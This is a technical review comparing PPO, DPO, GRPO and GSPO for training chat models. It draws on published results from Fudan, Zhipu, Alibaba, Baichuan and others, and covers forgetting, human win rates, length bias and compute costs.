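| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instruction following | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
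| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found the same pattern with a 3B Qwen model trained on mathematics, science questions and tool use without a KL penalty. Both groups attribute it to the policy learning from its own current responses. Such training shifts probability among responses the model already produces, while supervised training can pull the model towards text it would rarely produce.

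In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models on the new task predicted how much the model forgot. A curve fitted to KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image task and 71% in the language models. But Chen and colleagues found that this relationship did not always hold in their setting. They also ran GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and with none, and forgetting was similar except when Llama models learned instruction following, the closest of their tasks to ordinary chat training.

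These results suggest that PPO's alignment tax should usually be modest, but they don't rule out the problems that worried Fudan and Zhipu. The two studies behind these results rewarded correct answers, so the policy had no faulty reward model to exploit. They also measured average benchmark scores, which would be unlikely to show that a model had forgotten its name. Learning from its own responses doesn't protect a model from this either, because Zhipu's SFT model probably already called itself "an AI assistant" occasionally.

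Both remedies add text that the policy did not write, which is in some tension with this research. The risk seems small when the text is close to what the model would write. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues built supervised labels as close as possible to the original model's predictions, and training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. The policy has already been trained on pre-training text and SFT examples, so they should do little harm at a moderate weight. For JSON, a team could reduce the risk further by using valid responses from its own SFT model instead of human-written ones.

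More direct support for mixing in old data comes from outside PPO. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) tested the idea with LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Combining approximate replay of earlier training data with a weak KL penalty cut forgetting more than sevenfold on average, and the model learned the new task just as well. A penalty ten times stronger almost eliminated forgetting but slightly reduced learning. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a model without a KL penalty kept forgetting what it had learned in SFT, while a stronger penalty made new problems harder to learn. This trade-off resembles the one Alibaba described for its pre-training loss.

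### Earlier checkpoints as teachers

By 2026, some developers were still replaying old data. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing in part of the base model's original instruction-following data and new responses from the unmodified model, an approach similar to Zhipu's pairs. Others had added a separate stage to restore lost abilities. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), from Nvidia, reports that RLHF could weaken instruction following. Nvidia's developers took the best earlier checkpoint for each kind of task and trained the final model to match those checkpoints on responses it had generated itself, a method called on-policy distillation.

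Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) ends with a similar stage to recover skills from earlier SFT and reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, and each token gets the advantage

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\theta(a_t|s_t)}$$

If the policy gives the word "an" a 90% probability and the teacher gives it 2%, the advantage is about −3.8, and training makes the word less likely. This is the same log-ratio as in PPO's KL penalty, with the sign reversed and an earlier checkpoint in place of the reference model. Here, though, no reward offsets it, and the developers choose prompts to cover the skills they want to restore. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes the teacher as a memory of an earlier training stage.

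Distillation needs no human-written answers, but it still needs the right prompts. GLM-5 drew them from the training sets of the earlier stages. If those sets had contained no question about the model's name, this stage would have had no direct way to restore the correct answer.

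## Comparing the trained models with SFT, DPO and critic-free training

Tests for lost abilities can show what PPO damaged, but a team also needs to know whether people prefer the new answers. Human raters preferred the PPO model to the SFT model in each of the evaluations by Fudan, Zhipu and Alibaba, though the size of the improvement depended heavily on the type of prompt.

### Human ratings against the SFT models

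Zheng and colleagues at Fudan tested the PPO-max and SFT models on prompts kept out of training. On English "harmless" prompts, annotators preferred the PPO-max model's response 62% of the time and the SFT model's 5% of the time. The gap was much smaller on English "helpful" prompts, at 44% to 30%. PPO-max also beat SFT on both kinds of prompt in Chinese.

The SFT model had plenty of room to improve on the harmless prompts, because it could recognise simple harmful requests but still gave harmful answers when a user pushed it. A model can win many of these comparisons just by learning to decline. The result on helpful prompts is more relevant to ordinary chat, but it is less certain. With 100 prompts, for example, a lead of 14 points would have a standard error of about 8.5 points.

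GPT-4's judgments were similar to those of the human evaluators, but with more ties on the English harmless prompts and a larger improvement on the English helpful ones. Zheng and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare their models with ChatGPT, but only on harmless prompts. PPO-max cut the share of comparisons lost to ChatGPT from 45% to 24% in English and from 37% to 29% in Chinese. They call this performance comparable with ChatGPT's in the paper's introduction, but acknowledge in the evaluation section that their models still lagged behind.

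Zhipu's test was broader. Hou and colleagues wrote 400 Chinese instructions, 50 for each of eight kinds of task, and had two annotators compare the 32B model's responses before and after PPO:

| Task | PPO won | Tie | SFT won | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 40% | 52% | 8% | 32 |
| Role-play | 42% | 42% | 16% | 26 |
| Knowledge | 36% | 50% | 14% | 22 |
| Programming | 22% | 72% | 6% | 16 |
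| Semantic extraction | 30% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| Multilingual | 32% | 44% | 24% | 8 |
| Logic | 20% | 64% | 16% | 4 |
| Mathematics | 16% | 70% | 14% | 2 |
| All tasks | 30% | 55% | 15% | 15 |

The overall lead of 15 points has a standard error of about 3, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. For a single task, the standard error is between 7 and 11 points. The gains in writing, role-play and knowledge are therefore fairly secure, but the results for mathematics and logic are consistent with no improvement.

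Hou and colleagues offer a sensible explanation: annotators respond more to style and format than to careful reasoning, so the reward model learns to do the same. They did not expect the gain in programming, because in their experience the reward model has trouble finding errors in code. But most of the programming instructions were requests for practical guidance, such as how to set up the Anaconda software on Linux, and a model can get better at giving such guidance without writing better programs.

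Fudan's and Zhipu's win rates are hard to compare because Zhipu told its annotators to be generous with ties. Counting a tie as half a win gives Zhipu's model 57.5% and Fudan's model 57% on English helpful prompts. Without ties, the rates are 67% and 59%. Either way, the typical improvement in helpfulness was modest.

Alibaba had three annotators rank responses to 300 Chinese instructions on knowledge, language understanding, creative writing, coding and mathematics. The responses came from the 7B and 14B SFT versions of Qwen, the 14B RLHF version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Alibaba compared its models indirectly, by plotting each one's wins, ties and losses against GPT-3.5. The RLHF model did clearly better than both SFT models and worse than GPT-4. The comparison between the two 14B models is the most informative because they differ only in the RLHF stage.

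### PPO against DPO at Zhipu

Beating the SFT model doesn't show that PPO was worth its trouble, because a simpler method might have done as well. Zhipu tried the obvious alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on stored pairs of responses without a critic. For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)}\Big)$$

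The loss falls as the policy makes the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the SFT model. The constant $\beta$ controls how much a given change affects the loss. DPO doesn't need a reward model, but Zhipu first used its own to pick pairs of responses with different scores.

The team compared the methods on AlignBench, the Chinese benchmark on which GPT-4 scores each answer out of 10:

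| Model | AlignBench score | Mean response length (tokens) | Change in length from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6B, SFT | 4.58 | 255.3 | |
| 6B, DPO | 4.80 | 427.5 | +67% |
| 6B, PPO | 4.90 | 237.4 | −7% |
| 32B, SFT | 6.37 | 305.6 | |
| 32B, DPO | 6.68 | 410.9 | +34% |
| 32B, PPO | 6.75 | 379.6 | +24% |

PPO scored slightly higher at both sizes. If two models' scores for the same question typically differ by 2 points, the standard error of the mean difference over 683 questions is about 0.08. PPO's lead of 0.07 at 32B is smaller than that, but its gain of 0.38 over the SFT model is almost five times the standard error.

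PPO's lead over DPO at 32B also depends on one category, logic. Logic and mathematics together make up half of the overall AlignBench score, and PPO beat DPO in logic by 6.02 to 5.60. That result alone adds about 0.1 to PPO's overall score, more than its whole lead over DPO. DPO scored higher in mathematics, writing, open questions and role-play. These are mostly the kinds of task where human evaluators saw the largest gains from PPO over SFT, so PPO would not necessarily have won a human comparison with DPO. Zhipu's human evaluation covered only the PPO and SFT models.

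PPO has one advantage over DPO in principle: it learns from responses that the latest policy generated, so it can correct new mistakes, while DPO learns only from responses collected earlier. How much this helps depends on how well a team runs PPO. In the Tsinghua-led study of the two methods, basic PPO made a programming model worse than its SFT version.

### Longer answers and the judges who prefer them

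GPT-4 tends to score longer answers higher, so part of the improvement on AlignBench might come from length. Hou and colleagues acknowledge this for creative writing. They also write that every trained model gave longer responses than its SFT version, but their table shows that the 6B PPO model's responses became shorter.

With PPO, the 6B model gained 0.32 points while writing about 18 fewer tokens per response, so a preference for length can't explain the gain. At 32B, responses got longer as scores rose, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from length. DPO's responses were longer than PPO's at both sizes, so a preference for length would, if anything, understate PPO's small lead over DPO. A benchmark that corrects for length, such as AlpacaEval 2.0, would give a better estimate.

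Human ratings only partly solve this problem, since Zhipu's annotators also tended to prefer longer responses. The 32B model's win over SFT may partly reflect that preference.

### What a 32B run cost

Training a 32B model took Zhipu 8 to 16 servers for two to three days, or roughly 3,000 to 9,200 processor-hours. The team trained for 600 to 800 iterations.

Generation took up most of that time because each new token requires another pass through the network, and a response can need hundreds or thousands of passes. Splitting a model's layers between groups of processors works well for SFT but leaves many processors idle during generation. Zhipu therefore gave up that technique for PPO but could keep it for DPO.

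PPO also needs a lot of memory. In a common training setup, a model being trained takes about 16 bytes per parameter for its weights, gradients and optimizer state, while a frozen model takes 2 bytes. If all four models in the PPO loop have 32 billion parameters, the policy and the critic take 512 GB each and the two frozen models take 64 GB each, for a total of 1,152 GB. Removing the critic reduces that total by 44%.

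### GRPO step by step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) makes exactly this saving. It replaces the critic's prediction with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to one prompt.
2. A reward model, or a program that checks answers, gives each response a score $r_i$.
3. The loop turns each score into an advantage by comparing it with the rest of the group:

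$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. Every token in a response receives that response's advantage.
5. The policy learns from PPO's clipped objective. If the team uses a KL penalty, it usually goes straight into the loss instead of being deducted from the reward.

Suppose four responses to a prompt score 1.0, 1.4, 0.2 and 1.4. Their mean is 1.0 and their standard deviation about 0.49, so the advantages are 0, 0.82, −1.63 and 0.82. Training makes the second and fourth responses more likely and the third less likely.

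GRPO therefore solves some of the problems that occupied the four PPO teams and leaves others alone:

| Problem in PPO | With GRPO |
|---|---|
| Choosing the critic's starting weights and warming it up | Gone |
| Choosing $\lambda$ | Gone |
| Reward offsets between prompts | Removed by the group mean |
| Errors in the reward model | Unchanged |
| Drift from the SFT model | Unchanged |
| Time spent on generation | Unchanged or worse |
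| Finding which tokens earned the reward | Not attempted |

GRPO can make generation less efficient because it needs several responses to every prompt. With 128 responses, PPO can cover 128 prompts, while GRPO with groups of eight covers only 16.

GRPO has its own weakness. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that if all or none of the responses in a group solve a problem, every advantage is zero, and the policy learns nothing except from any KL term. In a group of eight, every response is correct 43% of the time if the model solves the problem 90% of the time, and every response is wrong 92% of the time if it solves the problem 1% of the time. The researchers therefore collected responses until they had a full batch with nonzero advantages, which requires generating still more text.

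Reward-model scores rarely tie exactly, so chat runs mostly avoid this problem, though they still risk inflating tiny differences in score.

The original version of GRPO also averages the loss over each response's tokens. It therefore penalizes each token of a bad 1,000-token response a tenth as much as each token of a bad 100-token response, so training does less to discourage long, bad answers.

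### Baichuan replaces PPO for chat

GRPO is best known for training models to reason, but developers used it for chat early on. DeepSeek applied it to general preference training in 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this brought the model closer to human preferences and improved benchmark scores, especially where SFT examples were scarce.

Baichuan published the most useful comparison. In October 2024, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, described trying both PPO and GRPO, with three responses per prompt for GRPO. The differences on three tests of how well a model follows instructions were small:

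| Benchmark | GRPO's result relative to PPO's |
|---|---|
| FollowBench | +3.7% |
| CFBench | +1.0% |
| SysBench | −0.5% |

Baichuan chose GRPO because it saved nearly half of the training resources, which fits the rough memory estimate above. Lin and colleagues also found that GRPO beat both DPO and KTO, a method that learns from responses marked as good or bad. They say GRPO needed only slightly more resources than those methods. This is hard to reconcile with Zhipu's long generation times unless Lin and colleagues were counting processors rather than hours.

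These results support the claim that Baichuan could drop the critic without losing much, but they don't show that GRPO gives better answers. Baichuan developed two of the three benchmarks, no human raters compared the two models, and a poorly tuned PPO run could explain differences of this size.

Baichuan kept its KL penalty and separately worked to improve the reward model, the weak point that GRPO doesn't address. Annotators gave each response an absolute rating as well as a rank, and Baichuan trained the reward model to predict both. An ordinary pairwise reward model might assign a larger score gap to two bad responses than to a bad one and a perfect one, which encourages shortcuts in the policy. Lin and colleagues found the new reward model more robust. During training they also tested saved checkpoints on each category of task and adjusted the mix of prompts when one category fell behind.

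### Alibaba moves from tokens to whole responses

Alibaba also moved away from PPO, but its published reasons concern reasoning models. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (July 2025), Zheng, Liu and colleagues objected that PPO's critic is usually about as large as the policy and that a reliable one is hard to train, especially for long responses. (This Zheng is not the Fudan author.) They also found that GRPO could make very large models collapse, often irreversibly. Returning to an earlier checkpoint and retuning the settings did not fix the run, so saving checkpoints may offer less protection here than in chat runs.

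Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba blame the token-level ratio $\rho_t$, which GRPO inherits from PPO, for adding noise that builds up over a long response. The ratio is meant to correct for the difference between the current policy and the slightly older one that generated the responses. But this correction works as an average over many samples, and training has only one sampled token at each position.

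Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio for the whole response:

$$s_i = \Big(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i|x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i|x)}\Big)^{1/|y_i|}$$

where $|y_i|$ is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios, so it stays very close to 1. The team set the clip to run from 0.9997 to 1.0004, compared with 0.8 to 1.27 for its GRPO baseline. Suppose a good response has 1,000 tokens, and one of them becomes twice as likely while the rest stay the same. The response's ratio is then 1.0007, and GSPO ignores the whole response in that update. GRPO would ignore only the one token. This helps to explain why GSPO clipped about 100 times as many tokens as GRPO, yet still learned faster for the same amount of compute.

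The problem was worst in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. In one such model, a 30B Qwen3, about 10% of the sub-networks chosen for a response changed after every update, so the token ratios fluctuated even when the model's writing had hardly changed. Alibaba had previously stabilized GRPO by recording which sub-networks were originally chosen and reusing them. GSPO trained steadily without that step in tests on mathematics and programming, and Alibaba used it for its latest Qwen3 models.

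The method seems to work, but perhaps not for the reason its developers give. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) tested two versions on a Qwen3 model of the same size. One used the response-level ratio both to weight the update and to clip it, and the other used it only for clipping. The learning curves mostly overlapped, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from clipping. This is to be expected if the limits are as tight as Alibaba's, because the weights on most of the unclipped responses are then almost exactly 1.

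Treating a response as a single unit has drawbacks. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) notes that the shared ratio hides differences between tokens and that the tight clip may slow learning. *HISPO* (2026) criticizes GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of a chain of reasoning. Alibaba's paper anticipates part of this criticism by offering a variant with a separate advantage for each token, intended for multi-turn conversations.

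Fudan's PPO used the same token-level ratio without such trouble, probably because its small updates to an ordinary 7B model kept the ratios close to 1. Based on Alibaba's evidence, a chat team with a small model has little reason to switch.

### Zhipu separates reasoning from chat

By February 2026, Zhipu had split its single PPO run into stages. *GLM-5* describes reinforcement learning first for reasoning, then for agents that write software or search the web, and then for general chat. A final distillation stage restores lost skills.

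Zhipu's reasoning stage builds on GRPO. It samples 32 responses per prompt, scores each as pass or fail, and drops the KL penalty to speed up improvement. For agents, Zhipu subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. Its previous model, GLM-4.5, instead learned agent tasks through repeated self-distillation and rewards for the final outcome.

Zhipu still had stability problems after removing the critic. One program generates the responses and another trains the model, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token. Zhipu discards any token for which these probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Another problem came from a fast routine for choosing which earlier tokens the model attends to, which gave slightly different results each time. Performance and the policy's entropy then dropped sharply within a few training steps.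 Zhipu fixed this by using a slower routine that always gave the same result.

The chat stage, which looks more familiar, has to improve accuracy, emotional tone and the quality of writing, translation and role-play, most of which a program can't check. Zhipu combines fixed rules with two kinds of learned reward. Ordinary reward models give steady scores with little computation but are easier to exploit. Language models that write out an evaluation are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. The team also adds responses by skilled human writers, because models trained only on generated text drift towards wordy, formulaic answers. This drift is a milder form of what Fudan had called pattern collapse, and changing the optimizer would not have fixed it.

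### The case for keeping the critic

ByteDance published leading methods both with and without a critic. Starting from the same 32B base model, VAPO, which has a critic, scored ten points higher on AIME than the critic-free DAPO. VAPO combined several changes, so the critic may not account for the whole difference. Still, this result and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's results at up to 397B parameters counter Alibaba's concern that critics can't scale to long responses and large models.

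A good critic can score parts of a response separately, whereas GRPO rewards or penalises the whole response. If a model reasons correctly for 5,000 tokens and then makes a mistake in the last line, GRPO makes all 5,000 less likely. A critic that scores the correct reasoning highly can limit the penalty to the end. PPO with a critic can also train on a single response per prompt, so the same number of generated responses covers more prompts.

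Agents seem to need finer credit assignment most, because one attempt may include dozens of actions. Yet *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that GRPO is fast becoming the standard for training them, mainly because it doesn't need a critic, which takes a lot of memory. In one set of *3SPO* (2026) experiments on WebShop, a simulated online shop, agents trained with PPO completed 51.5% of tasks and those trained with GRPO completed 56.8%. Newer critic-free methods that assign credit to individual steps did much better than either. Finer credit therefore helps, but a critic is only one way to get it.

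For chat, leaving the critic out is the better choice on balance. A critic has less credit to assign across a 300-token response than across a long chain of reasoning, and Baichuan lost almost nothing by removing it. A team that already has a stable PPO run has no strong evidence that switching would improve its answers. A team starting now could save a lot of memory, avoid several decisions about the critic, and put that effort into its reward model.
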